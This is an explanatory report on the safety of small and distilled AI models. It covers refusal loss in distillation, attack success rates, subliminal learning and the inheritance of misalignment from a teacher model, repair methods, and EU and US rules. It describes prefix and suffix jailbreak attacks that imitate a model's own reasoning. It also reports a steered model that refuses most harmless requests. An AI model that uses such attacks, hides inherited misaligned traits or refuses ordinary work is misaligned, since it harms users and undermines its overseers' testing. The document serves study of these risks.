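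The tests also included two kinds of attack that imitate a model's own reasoning. A prompt suffix attack ends the user's request with a passage that reads like a model eagerly planning the task. A response prefix attack puts the same passage at the start of the model's reply, so the model continues as if it had already agreed. On average, the stronger suffix attacks raised the success rate by 3 to 5 percentage points and the stronger prefix attacks by 35 to 41 points.

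The largest model distilled from R1 showed the clearest decline in safety. On AdvBench, a set of 520 harmful requests, suffix attacks succeeded 7.9% of the time against Llama 3.1 70B and 58.6% of the time against the distilled model. DeepSeek started from Llama 3.3, so some of the increase may come from differences between the two Llama versions. But the starting model had already been safety-trained, which makes this result the best evidence here that distillation can damage refusals a model has already learned.

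The later Qwen3 8B student did not follow this pattern on SorryBench, another set of harmful requests, when both models reasoned before answering.

| Attack success rate (lower is better) | Qwen3 8B | R1 student |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger suffix attack | 16.1% | 9.0% |
| Stronger prefix attack | 36.5% | 37.3% |

Distillation also made the 32-billion-parameter Qwen student more resistant to suffix attacks. Li and colleagues nevertheless concluded that distilling reasoning into a model systematically weakens its safety. In their overall ranking, which averages each model's worst result on the five sets of prompts, the R1 students were one of the three most vulnerable model families.

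The scoring may exaggerate how unsafe the distilled models are. A reasoning model's response counted as unsafe if either its reasoning or its final answer was harmful. The judge, a model from Alibaba's Qwen family, sometimes flagged reasoning in which the model discussed a harmful request before refusing it. An ordinary Llama model that refuses immediately has no reasoning for the judge to flag.

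### Size or training

The Huawei study's results suggest that small size alone does not make a model unsafe. The safest of the 32 models was OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, which did better than the 120-billion-parameter version. Llama 3.1 8B also beat two newer and larger models, ByteDance's Seed-OSS-36B and the 106-billion-parameter GLM-4.5-Air. Within most families, the larger models were more vulnerable, although Google's Gemma models became safer with size.

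Comparisons between companies can't isolate the effect of size, because each company trains its models differently. Two versions of Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B make a cleaner test. The stronger suffix attack succeeded on 16.8% of SorryBench prompts against the April 2025 version, but on only 2.0% against the reasoning version released in July. The stronger prefix attack's success rate fell from 35.0% to 15.2%. The models were the same size, so the improvement must have come from training.

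Size seems to matter more among very small models. Deniz and colleagues found that the overall score of Alibaba's Qwen3.5 models rose from 59.0 at 0.8 billion parameters to 73.4 at 4 billion, but only to 76.3 at 27 billion. That score includes factual accuracy and code security, so part of the improvement up to 4 billion is in ability rather than alignment. On jailbreaks alone, Qwen3.5 improved from 62.8 at 2 billion parameters to 98.6 at 4 billion. Gemma 3's jailbreak score fell slightly, from 53.5 at 1 billion to 48.0 at 27 billion.

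American companies' small models did well in the same tests. The models that Deniz and colleagues list as GPT-5, Gemini 3 and Claude-4.5 were GPT-5 mini, a Gemini 3 Flash preview and Claude Haiku 4.5. They came first, second and joint third overall, ahead of R1 and the full GPT-4o. Haiku scored 98.5 on jailbreaks, GPT-5 mini 90.2 and Gemini 3 Flash 70.3. The researchers left the companies' own filters on, which gave these models an advantage over downloadable ones.

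The Huawei researchers tried their attack on commercial models too, and found a much larger difference between companies than between Google's tiers.

| Attack success rate on AdvBench | Without the attack | With the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.8% | 83.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1.5% | 75.8% |
| GPT-4o mini | 1.7% | 1.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.2% | 0.2% |

Flash was somewhat easier to attack than Pro, but both were far more vulnerable than OpenAI's older small model. Part of the gap may come from how each company's API handles a reply that the user has already started, which a company can fix for all its tiers at once.

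### The cost of adding safety later

DeepSeek put the computing cost of training R1 at $294,000, assuming a rental price of $2 per GPU-hour. That excludes the roughly $6 million it had spent on the underlying model, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*. About $10,000 of the $294,000 was spent on producing the fine-tuning examples.

Researchers who had tested all six distilled models in Chinese later built a training set to make them safer. It had about 50,000 examples, 6% as many as DeepSeek's original set. At DeepSeek's average cost per example, the computing for a set that size would cost about $600. People would still have to choose the prompts and check the answers, which could easily cost more.

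In *RealSafe-R1* (2025), Yichi Zhang and colleagues had R1 write 15,000 examples in which it reasoned its way to a refusal, then fine-tuned R1's distilled models on them. The models became safer and kept the reasoning ability that had made them attractive. The researchers attributed this to using examples in R1's own style, which changed the models' existing behavior less.

DeepSeek could therefore probably have made its distilled models considerably safer for a small fraction of what it spent on R1. It did not explain why it skipped this step. It described the models as a resource for researchers, and may have expected developers to add any safeguards they needed.

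### Competition from free models

DeepSeek gave the distilled models away, so thin per-token profit margins can't explain the missing safety training. It also released them 18 months before the price war began. The models are therefore a poor guide to what OpenAI or Anthropic would do with a paid tier, where the company runs the model itself, can add filters and risks losing customers after a scandal.

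The distilled models do show how a rival could put pressure on those companies. Any hosting company can download a free model and sell access to it without having paid to develop it or make it safe. Buyers can easily see what the distilled models gained in mathematics and coding, but not what they lack in safety. Free models can also spread widely. Scientific American reported 10.9 million downloads of R1 itself. By 2026, DeepSeek was also undercutting American companies with its paid models.

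Li and colleagues suggest that the large differences between model families may reflect how much each developer invests in safety, but they had no spending figures to test this. They also found that several developers made their free models safer while competing on ability. Attacks succeeded 40.2% less often against Mistral's 14-billion-parameter model of December 2025 than against its 7-billion-parameter model of 2023, and Alibaba's newer Qwen models were much safer than its earlier ones.

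## Experiments on what a distilled model keeps

Most of DeepSeek's distilled models started without safety training, so their weak refusals don't show whether distillation removes good behaviour or only fails to add it. Other researchers have tested this more directly, some by distilling into small open models that already refused harmful requests, and others by checking whether a student model can pick up bad behaviour from training text that looks harmless.

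### Three methods of distillation

*Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues, 2026) compares three ways to train a student on a teacher. In the formulas below, T(v) and S(v) are the probabilities that the teacher and the student give to v as the next token.

A student can learn to match all of the teacher's probabilities. Training tries to minimise a quantity known as the loss, which here is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

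KL = Σ T(v) log(T(v) / S(v))

The sum covers every token in the vocabulary, and training adds up the result over every position in the text. The divergence is zero when the two sets of probabilities match. It grows when tokens that are likely under the teacher have low probability under the student.

Developers often soften the probabilities first with a setting called temperature, written τ. A model computes a raw score z(v) for each token and converts the scores into probabilities:

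T(v) = exp(z(v)/τ) / Σ exp(z(w)/τ)

At a temperature of τ = 1 these are the model's normal probabilities, and a higher temperature brings them closer together. If a teacher gives three tokens 98%, 1% and 1%, a temperature of 2 changes them to about 83%, 8% and 8%, so the less likely tokens count for more in training.

A student can also train on text the teacher wrote, as DeepSeek's did. The loss is −Σ log S(x), where S(x) is the probability the student assigns to each token x in the teacher's text.

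In on-policy distillation, the student writes an answer and the teacher scores each token x in it:

Loss = Σ (log S(x) − log T(x))

The loss is high when the student writes something to which it assigns a high probability and the teacher assigns a low one. Its average over many answers equals the reverse KL divergence, which is the KL divergence with the two models swapped. The student learns from its own mistakes, including some that would never appear in the teacher's text.

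### How a lost refusal can go unnoticed

All three losses are averages over the training prompts, and ordinary prompts usually far outnumber harmful ones. Suppose an answer can begin only with "Sure", "The" or "Sorry", and that "Sorry" begins a refusal. The numbers in this example are invented.

| First word | Teacher, ordinary prompt | Student, ordinary prompt | Teacher, harmful prompt | Student, harmful prompt |
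|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sure | 60% | 55% | 1% | 80% |
| The | 39% | 44% | 1% | 10% |
| Sorry | 1% | 1% | 98% | 10% |

The two models nearly agree on ordinary prompts, where the KL divergence between them is 0.0052. On harmful prompts, the student has almost stopped refusing, and the divergence is 2.17, about 420 times as large.

If one training prompt in 10,000 is harmful, the average loss is 0.9999 × 0.0052 + 0.0001 × 2.17, or about 0.0054. A student that refused as often as its teacher would have an average loss of 0.0052, so the lost refusal adds only about 0.0002. If the student moved one more percentage point of probability from "Sure" to "The" on ordinary prompts, the average would rise by about 0.0022, ten times as much. Correcting that small shift in wording would therefore reduce the loss more than restoring the refusal would.

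Reverse KL penalises the student more heavily on harmful prompts (3.51), but with the same mix of prompts this adds less than 0.0004 to the average loss. If the training data contain no harmful prompts, the change affects none of the losses.

Adding harmful prompts greatly helps a student keep its teacher's refusals. If one prompt in 100 were harmful, the lost refusal would account for about four-fifths of the average loss. A developer can therefore preserve refusals at little extra cost by including such prompts.

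### Distilling on harmless data

*Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment* (Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens to refusals when the training data are harmless. The experiments used three pairs of open models from Meta, Google and Alibaba. The student in each pair was the smaller model, which its maker had already trained to refuse harmful requests.

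| Family | Teacher | Student |
|---|---|---|
| Llama | 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 3.2, 3 billion |
| Gemma | 2, 9 billion | 2, 2 billion |
| Qwen | 2.5, 7 billion | 2.5, 3 billion |

The students trained on 11,435 ordinary instructions, such as a question about which percussion instruments are easy to learn. Half of the loss came from matching the teacher's probabilities and half from matching the dataset's reference answers. Training used LoRA, which saves compute by training a small set of added parameters and leaving the original ones unchanged.

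The researchers trained two versions of each student. One learned from text in the model's chat template, which uses special markers to show where the user's turn ends and the model's begins, and the other from the same content in plain text. Both then took the safety tests in chat format, the format customers would use.

| Attack success rate (lower is better) | Before distillation | After, plain text | After, chat format |
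|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, SORRY-Bench | 26.7% | 27.4% | 30.9% |
| Llama, HarmBench | 12.2% | 29.8% | 39.8% |
| Gemma, SORRY-Bench | 16.0% | 19.2% | 51.4% |
| Gemma, HarmBench | 11.6% | 14.3% | 19.6% |
| Qwen, SORRY-Bench | 36.3% | 34.9% | 41.0% |
| Qwen, HarmBench | 17.7% | 17.8% | 30.8% |

Harmless data in chat format made every student less safe on both tests, though the damage varied a lot by test and by model. On AdvBench, attacks succeeded at most 6% of the time after distillation, so a company that ran only that test could miss most of the problem.

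Plain text did much less harm than chat format, except that the success rate of HarmBench attacks on the plain-text Llama student rose from 12.2% to 29.8%. That result may be unstable, because a repeat with reverse KL gave only 12.6%. Chat format was still worse than plain text with reverse KL in all three model families.

The damage was greatest when both models used chat format. On SORRY-Bench, attacks on Gemma succeeded 51.4% of the time when both did, compared with 18.3% when only the student used chat format and 16.9% when only the teacher did.

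However, plain text improved the students' ability to follow ordinary instructions less than chat format did. Their scores rose from about 20–22 before distillation to about 24 with plain text and 29–30 with chat format. A company that distils a model to make it more useful would give up more than half of the improvement by using plain text. Mixing the two formats equally gave Gemma nearly all of the benefit (29.6, compared with 30.2 for chat format alone), but SORRY-Bench attacks still succeeded 38.9% of the time.

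Budathoki and colleagues also examined the models' activations. Earlier research had found that a model's refusals depend largely on one direction in its activations, which separates harmful prompts from harmless ones. After plain-text distillation, this direction was almost the same as before, with a similarity of 0.97 to 0.99 on a scale where 1 means identical. After distillation in chat format, the similarity was 0.53 to 0.75. Chat-format training had changed how the students represented harmful requests as well as how they answered them.

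Neither distillation nor small size seems essential to the problem. Gemma's SORRY-Bench figure was 53.2% when the researchers trained it on the reference answers without a teacher. The same training in chat format raised the figure for the 9-billion-parameter Gemma from 12.1% to 46.4%. Small models may be more exposed simply because companies are more likely to make them by further training on another model's output.

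### Subliminal learning

In July 2025, Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues reported in *Subliminal Learning* that a student can also acquire a trait that never appears in its training data. They told a teacher model that it loved an animal, such as owls, and asked it to continue lists of numbers. They discarded any answer that contained anything but numbers, then trained a student on the rest. The student, a copy of the same model without the instruction about owls, came to prefer owls too. With GPT-4.1 nano, then OpenAI's cheapest tier, the share of answers naming the owl as its favourite animal rose from about 12% to more than 60%.

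The effect mostly disappeared when the teacher and student came from different base models. Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem that helps explain why.

A hypothetical model has only two parameters, a and b. Its preference for owls depends only on b, and the number it writes is a + 0.1b. The teacher's training raises b by 1, so the teacher's number rises by 0.1. A student with the original values of a and b then trains to match that number. Each training step changes a parameter in proportion to its effect on the number, so a step of size 1 raises a by 0.1 and b by 0.01. The student's preference for owls increases slightly, although the student trained only on numbers.

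Suppose the student is a different model that writes a − 0.1b. To match the same increase, it raises a by 0.1 and lowers b by 0.01, which slightly weakens its preference for owls. The hidden signal passes on the teacher's preference only if both models link numbers and owls in the same way, as they do if they started as the same model.

The general proof has the same structure. Let Δ be the small change that training made to the teacher's parameters, and let J be the matrix that describes how each parameter affects the outputs. The teacher's outputs change by about JΔ. If a student with the same starting parameters takes one step of size η to reduce the squared difference from those outputs, its parameters change by ηJᵀJΔ. The dot product of this change and the teacher's is η‖JΔ‖², which can't be negative. The student therefore moves at least partly in the teacher's direction, unless the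 teacher's change has no effect on the outputs in the training data.

The theorem covers a single small step near the shared starting point. *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) explains that the theorem does not guarantee a whole training run will keep moving in that direction.

Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, tested a longer run on a small network that recognises handwritten digits, with ten outputs for the digits and three meaningless ones. The teacher learned to read digits. The student started from the same initial parameters as the teacher and trained on images of random noise, matching only the teacher's three meaningless outputs. It then identified 55% of real digits, compared with about 10% from guessing. When the researchers removed the small part of each training step that moved the student towards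 reading digits, its accuracy fell to 10%, but it still matched the meaningless outputs just as well.

### How robust the effect is

In language models, the effect can be fragile. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that it depended on how many parameters LoRA added and vanished when they trained the whole model. It also depended on the system prompt, the standing instructions at the start of a conversation. One Qwen student named the wolf as its favourite animal 50% of the time with the system prompt used in its training, but 13% of the time without one. The original model did so 9% of the time.

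Feng (2026), in *Subliminal learning happens at every rank*, replied that the earlier experiments had used too little data and the same learning rate for every setting. With better learning rates and up to a million examples, subliminal learning appeared with every size of LoRA and when training the whole model. A company distilling a commercial model could easily use that much data, so the need for more examples offers little protection.

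Sharing a base model matters a lot but isn't necessary. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) ran thousands of number experiments on small open Pythia models. When teacher and student were the same model, 97% of students ended up liking the animal more than any comparison student did, typically by 35 percentage points. Between Pythia models of different sizes, only 18% did, typically by about 2 points.

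On-policy distillation transferred traits between different models more reliably. In Tang and colleagues' experiments, it passed on a preference for bears in 26 of 30 model pairs. Unexpectedly, the smallest Pythia model passed the preference to much larger ones but picked up little from them. This is mildly reassuring for small models distilled from a flagship, although the evidence comes from one family of very small models and one harmless trait.

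### Whether misalignment passes to a student

Askin and colleagues tested a more worrying trait, misalignment. They trained a teacher, Llama 3.1 8B, to give bad medical or sports answers, which made it misaligned on other subjects too. The student, the original Llama 3.1 8B, learned from this teacher on harmless prompts. Some covered a broad range of everyday subjects, and others were maths problems. For the everyday prompts, the researchers removed misaligned answers from the teacher's text before training the student.

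The table shows how often the student gave coherent but misaligned answers to medical and sports questions. The rate was 6.7% for the student before training and 83.3% for the teacher.

| Training method | Everyday prompts | Maths problems |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher's text | 57.6% | 25.6% |
| On-policy distillation | 67.2% | 24.5% |
| Matching the teacher's probabilities | 71.5% | 31.8% |

The student became badly misaligned with every method, even though it saw only answers that had passed the filter or, in on-policy distillation, answers it had written itself. Filtering the student's answers also didn't help in a similar experiment with on-policy distillation on Qwen3 14B. Maths problems transferred much less of the misalignment, even though they supplied more than six times as many examples.

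So a company can't show that a student is safe just by reading its training data. If the flagship had a flaw that testers missed, the student could inherit it from text that looks normal. Testing the student's behaviour could reveal the flaw, which is an argument for repeating behaviour evaluations on every tier.

The risk for commercial small models depends on how companies make them. A pruned or quantized model inherits the flagship's parameters, including any flaws they encode. Google's Flash models learn from a teacher's probabilities, the method that passed on the most misalignment here, but a Flash model of a different size can't start from the same parameters as Pro. It is therefore probably less likely to inherit a hidden trait from Pro than the student in this experiment, which began as the same model as its teacher. The risk may be higher between successive Flash models, since Google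 builds each one on the last.

### The cost of restoring refusals

Good behaviour can also pass from teacher to student. Askin and colleagues took students they had deliberately misaligned and trained them with a well-behaved teacher on the same everyday prompts. All three methods returned misalignment to near its original level. Bad teachers had only partly corrupted their students, so good teachers had a more complete effect, perhaps because the original models had already had extensive safety training.

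Li, An and colleagues (2026), in *SafeSteer*, developed a particularly cheap way to strengthen refusals:

1. They compare a model's activations on 160 harmful and 160 harmless prompts to find its refusal direction. Adding this direction to the activations turns a copy of the model into a teacher that refuses almost everything.
2. They identify the 50 tokens whose probabilities the change raises most consistently, such as "illegal" and "unethical".
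3. The original model writes eight answers to each of 100 harmful prompts. On-policy distillation then moves its probabilities towards the teacher's, but only for those 50 tokens, so the rest of its behaviour changes little.

The training makes one pass through the 100 prompts on two Nvidia H100 chips. Even if that took ten hours, it would cost only $60 at $3 per chip-hour (both the time and the hourly price are assumed).

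| Model | Average attack success before | After | General ability before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 2.87% | 0.91% | 71.7 | 71.4 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 4.59% | 1.48% | 68.9 | 69.2 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 5.26% | 4.06% | 63.6 | 62.9 |
| Llama 3 8B | 3.75% | 3.54% | 63.6 | 63.2 |

SafeSteer removed about two-thirds of the successful attacks on the Qwen models but did little for the larger Llama. All four models already refused most harmful requests, and the method only works on a model that has some ability to refuse. The results therefore don't show that spending $60 would repair a student that had lost that ability in distillation.

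There is more direct evidence that such repairs work. RealSafe-R1 made DeepSeek's distilled models safer with 15,000 examples. In a small test on 40 harmful prompts, Budathoki and colleagues added the original refusal direction back to the students they had distilled with plain text. Without further training, attack success fell from 15% to 5% on Llama and to zero on Gemma and Qwen. But a product could not simply leave such a direction switched on. SafeSteer's teacher, which works in much the same way, refused at least 95% of harmless requests, including one for advice on cleaning a showerhead.

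Repairs can also make a model less safe. When SafeSteer used the unmodified Llama 3 8B to select the 50 tokens, the method picked mostly line breaks, and attack success on one test rose from 1% to 75%. Training on a mixture of safe and helpful answers, a more conventional method tested for comparison, raised Llama 3 8B's average from 3.75% to 15.76%. A company would have to test the repaired model thoroughly for new weaknesses and excessive refusals, which would probably cost far more than the training.

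The price of training is a poor excuse for selling a small model that no longer refuses harmful requests. If low selling prices do limit safety work on these models, they are more likely to reduce the staff time spent checking the result than the training itself.

### Quantization and pruning

Quantization is most directly connected to price because a company can use it to cut the cost of serving a model it has already trained. *Decoding Compressed Trust* (Junyuan Hong, Jinhao Duan and colleagues, 2024) compared quantization with pruning by applying five compression methods to three open models and measuring eight aspects of trustworthiness, including privacy, fairness and resistance to adversarial prompts.

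Models stored at 4 bits per parameter were about as trustworthy as the originals, and moderate quantization improved some ethics and fairness scores. At 3 bits, trustworthiness fell significantly. Pruning did more harm, and removing half of the parameters significantly reduced trustworthiness.

A company can therefore make a model considerably cheaper to run without making it less safe, but it has to know at what point safety starts to decline. That point may differ between models and between kinds of behaviour. If a company lowered a model's precision after publishing its system card, the published scores would no longer exactly describe the model customers were using.

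### From open models to commercial ones

Most of these experiments used models with fewer than 15 billion parameters, and several used LoRA. Companies can train all of a model's parameters, use far more data and add safety training after distillation. The prompt-template study deliberately left out safety examples, so it shows what happens when nobody tries to preserve the model's refusals.

Published scores suggest that companies protect refusals in their small models. GPT-5.6 Luna gave safe answers to severe biology requests as often as the flagship did, and Claude Haiku 4.5 refused harmful requests about as reliably as Sonnet 4.5. If distillation weakened refusals in either model, its maker seems to have fixed the problem before release, as far as those tests show.

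Subliminal learning has a stronger link to commercial models, because Cloud and colleagues found it in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models, including nano, through OpenAI's own fine-tuning service. Nief and colleagues note that the effect was more consistent there than in open models, but they could not investigate why because OpenAI doesn't disclose how the service trains a model. Outsiders also don't know which commercial tiers share a base model, which would help most in judging whether a hidden flaw could pass from one to another. A company could disclose this in one sentence of a system card without revealing anything else about how it trains its models.

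## What laws and company policies require of smaller models

The European Union and California both regulate advanced AI models, and they decide which models face the strictest rules mainly by how much computation was used to train them. A small model can fall below the laws' computation thresholds even if it is as capable as a recent flagship. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic also have safety policies, which apply based on what a model can do and so can cover small models that the laws leave out. However, the companies can rewrite these policies.

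### The EU AI Act

The AI Act's rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) sort models by the number of arithmetic operations used to train them.

Under the EU's AI Act, a model that can produce language normally counts as general-purpose if its training used more than 10²³ operations. Its maker must keep technical documentation, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. None of these requirements involves safety testing. Above 10²⁵ operations, the Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk, meaning a risk specific to the most advanced models that could affect the whole European market. The maker must then also evaluate the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against cyberattacks.

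A common estimate of training computation is 6 × parameters × tokens. A model trained on 40 trillion tokens (an invented figure) would pass 10²⁵ at about 42 billion parameters and 10²⁶, California's limit, at about 417 billion. Many small models are probably below the higher limit and some below the lower one, but companies rarely publish enough for outsiders to check.

A model above the 10²⁵ limit is only presumed to belong in the strict category. A company can argue that such a model isn't advanced enough to belong there, but it can't cite safeguards as the reason. A model whose abilities match those of the most advanced models belongs in the category however little computation it took, and the Commission can put a model there on its own initiative.

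For a distilled model, the total depends on how the company made it:

- The computation a teacher spends on writing private training data counts, including the answers the company discards. If the teacher writes 100 answers and the company keeps 10, all 100 count.
- The teacher's own training doesn't count.
- If the small model reuses another model's parameters, the training behind those parameters counts. A pruned flagship therefore starts with the flagship's total.
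- Evaluations and red-teaming don't count, so a company can't push a model over the limit by testing it more.

The Commission also treats everything a company develops from one large pre-training run as the same model. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) concludes that smaller variants of a general-purpose model stay within the general-purpose rules. A distilled model that had its own pre-training run seems unlikely to share its teacher's systemic-risk status, because there would otherwise be little point in leaving the teacher's training out of the total. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the question.

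Under the timetable in the guidelines, the Commission could begin fining companies on 2 August 2026, three days after OpenAI cut Luna's price by 80%. Models that were on the European market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. These models include GPT-4.1 mini, which OpenAI released without a system card.

### State laws and a possible federal override

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The total includes later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications, according to Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). The law doesn't mention the computation a larger "teacher" model uses to generate training data for a smaller one. Developers must produce safety frameworks, report incidents and protect whistleblowers, as Brookings' *What is California’s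 AI safety law* explains. Companies with annual revenue above $500 million have the most extensive duties.

*California SB 53* (2025) addresses catastrophic risk, such as a model contributing to 50 or more deaths or serious injuries, or to $1 billion in damage. It would not cover emotional dependence encouraged by a small model, even if training that model took enough computation to meet the law's threshold. Legislators knowingly left out weaker models, and wrote in the law that models "behind the frontier" may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and need further legislation.

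The first version of New York's RAISE Act covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a computing cost above $100 million, as well as models distilled from them at a computing cost above $5 million, according to a legal summary on JD Supra. The final version, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in March 2026, dropped the dollar thresholds and the distillation clause, which had plainly covered small models. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) describes the new definition as following California's. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, and a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will be able to make further rules (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026), which might clarify how the law treats small models.

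Illinois has also enacted a frontier AI law, which the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares with the other two.

Congress could override all three. A bipartisan House draft in June proposed suspending state AI laws for three years. A safety group objected that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported that by September, Senate negotiators also wanted to override state laws, while giving AI companies a duty of care and letting the government block unsafe models. Depending on how Congress defined it, the duty of care could apply equally to cheap and expensive models.

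Neither draft had become law by early December. President Trump had signed an executive order to limit state regulation of AI, but an executive order can't repeal a state law. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) expects the patchwork of state laws to survive the November elections, though a federal standard may follow.

### A distilled student under each law

Suppose a company trains a teacher model with 500 billion parameters using 10²⁶ operations. It then trains a student model with 20 billion parameters from scratch on the teacher's answers, using 10²⁴ operations. By the formula above, the student trains on about 8.3 trillion tokens.

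Generating a token takes about a third as much computation per parameter as training on one. If the teacher wrote all of the student's training text, generating it would take about 8.3 × 10²⁴ operations. Adding the student's own training would bring its total under the EU guidelines to 9.3 × 10²⁴, just below the systemic-risk limit. If the company had discarded one in ten of the teacher's answers, the total would be slightly above the limit. A more typical student that learned partly from public text would be well below it.

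New York's original law would probably not have covered this student model either. The Commission's guidelines assume in one example that an Nvidia H100 chip runs at half its peak speed. At that speed and $2 per chip-hour, the student's own training would cost about $1.1 million, well below the law's $5 million minimum. Writing the training text could add about $9 million, so coverage would have depended on whether New York counted that cost too.

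The table compares this student with a pruned copy of the teacher, which reuses the teacher's parameters.

| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Distilled student | Pruned copy of the teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU duties for general-purpose models | In force | Covered | Covered |
| EU duties for systemic risk | In force | Only if private training data push it past 10²⁵ | Covered |
| California's SB 53 | In force | Not covered | Probably covered |
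| New York's RAISE Act, original text | Replaced | Only if computing cost exceeds $5 million | Probably covered |
| New York's RAISE Act, final text | Starts 1 January 2027 | Not covered | Probably covered |

The only legal requirements certain to apply to a small model distilled from a larger one are the EU's requirements on documentation, copyright and training data. Two small models with the same price and abilities can therefore be subject to very different legal requirements, depending on how their developers made them.

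### The lighter route in the EU's Code of Practice

Companies can show that they comply with the AI Act by following a voluntary code. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have signed it, and xAI has signed only the safety chapter, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. Meta and DeepSeek aren't on the list of signatories, but they still have to obey the Act.

The safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) applies only to models with systemic risk. It lets companies do less work on a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The reference model must have had a full assessment that found its risks acceptable, or have been on the market before the Code came out in July 2025. The company must also know enough about the reference model to make the comparison, and have no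 other reason to think it unsafe.

The company makes the comparison separately for each kind of risk, in three steps:

1. It looks for ways in which the new model could cause harm and finds none that differ materially from those of the reference model.
2. It runs simple benchmarks, and the new model scores no higher than the reference model. The company may disregard small increases that don't materially add to the risk.
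3. It knows of no difference in the model's design, abilities, tendencies or safeguards that would materially increase the risk.

If a model passes, the company does not need to have independent outside evaluators assess it before release or give outsiders free access to test it afterwards. The company also does not have to publish a summary of its safety report, or update the report every six months as it otherwise would for its most capable models.

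The company still has to assess the model's risks itself, though it can reuse earlier work that remains valid. It must justify the comparison in a report to the AI Office, the EU body that supervises these models. One report can cover several models when their assessments depend on each other. The company must still maintain safeguards, monitor the model and report serious incidents.

The Code is in some respects stricter than what companies have published. Google relied on Gemini 3.1 Pro's safety results for 3.6 Flash, although 3.6 Flash did much better than 3.1 Pro on a machine learning benchmark. Google would find it hard to call that a small increase if the benchmark is relevant to one of the Code's risks, which include loss of control over AI that improves other AI.

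The third step also discourages a company from saving money on safeguards. If the company removes a filter from a small model that is about as capable as the reference model, the small model may no longer qualify for the lighter treatment. GPT-5.6 Luna has fewer classifiers than Sol, for example, so OpenAI would have to argue that Luna's weaker abilities make up for the difference.

The waiver on publication is harder to defend. The AI Office would see the company's reasoning, but a developer choosing between two cheap models would not, and buyers who can't compare models on safety will tend to choose on price. The waiver on outside evaluators largely matches what OpenAI already did with Sol and Luna.

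The Code also requires managers to check whether the people responsible for systemic risk have enough staff, money, information and computing power. It sets no minimum for these resources, but it suggests at least 20 working days for most evaluations, which is longer than the time between the releases of Gemini 3.7 Flash and 3.8 Flash.

### What makes a company test a small model

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers every frontier model that OpenAI plans to release, as well as distilled models whose abilities increase unexpectedly. A distilled model that performs as expected may therefore not need a new full evaluation, although OpenAI has to run some tests to find out whether it performs that way. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) described the framework as still the foundation of its approach when it published a separate document on how it complies with SB 53 and the EU Code.

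Mowshowitz criticised the narrow scope of OpenAI's policy in his thezvi post *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*. The policy covers a danger only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either sudden or impossible to remedy. That leaves out many of the harms most likely to come from a free chatbot, such as poor support for people in distress.

Google DeepMind's framework requires a new assessment after a material increase in performance, whether the increase came from distillation or from other training.

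Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) commits the company to publishing a Risk Report every three to six months. The report covers all publicly available models, including low-priced ones, but Anthropic can analyse similar models together if it justifies the grouping. Between reports, a public release requires a separate analysis only if the model is significantly more capable than every model whose risks Anthropic has already analysed, so distillation alone does not trigger one. Haiku will rarely meet that condition, because a larger Claude model will usually have come first.

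Anthropic's safeguards, unlike its reports, depend on each model's own abilities, which is why Haiku 5.5 has weapons filters despite its low price.

Lower costs make one of Anthropic's risk thresholds easier to reach. The company would consider AI research automated if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, which it defines as within a factor of five. A model that is capable enough but too expensive could cross that threshold once it became cheaper to run.

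### When a rival releases without safeguards

OpenAI may relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI promises first to confirm that the danger has changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly and check that it doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promises to remain more protective than the other developer. OpenAI reasons that its own safeguards prevent less harm if an attacker can use the other system.

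The change attracted attention because it could apply even to the most dangerous models. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would consider releasing a model with "critical risk" if a rival had already released a similar one. OpenAI had previously ruled out releasing anything above medium risk. Its promise to remain more protective gives limited reassurance, because almost any safeguard is more protective than none. The check on overall risk matters more, but OpenAI carries it out itself.

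Anthropic made a broader change in February 2026. Until then, its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) had committed it not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. It now separates what it will do regardless of competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry. It argues that if a careful company stops while others continue, the least careful ones set the pace. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told *Time* that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*.

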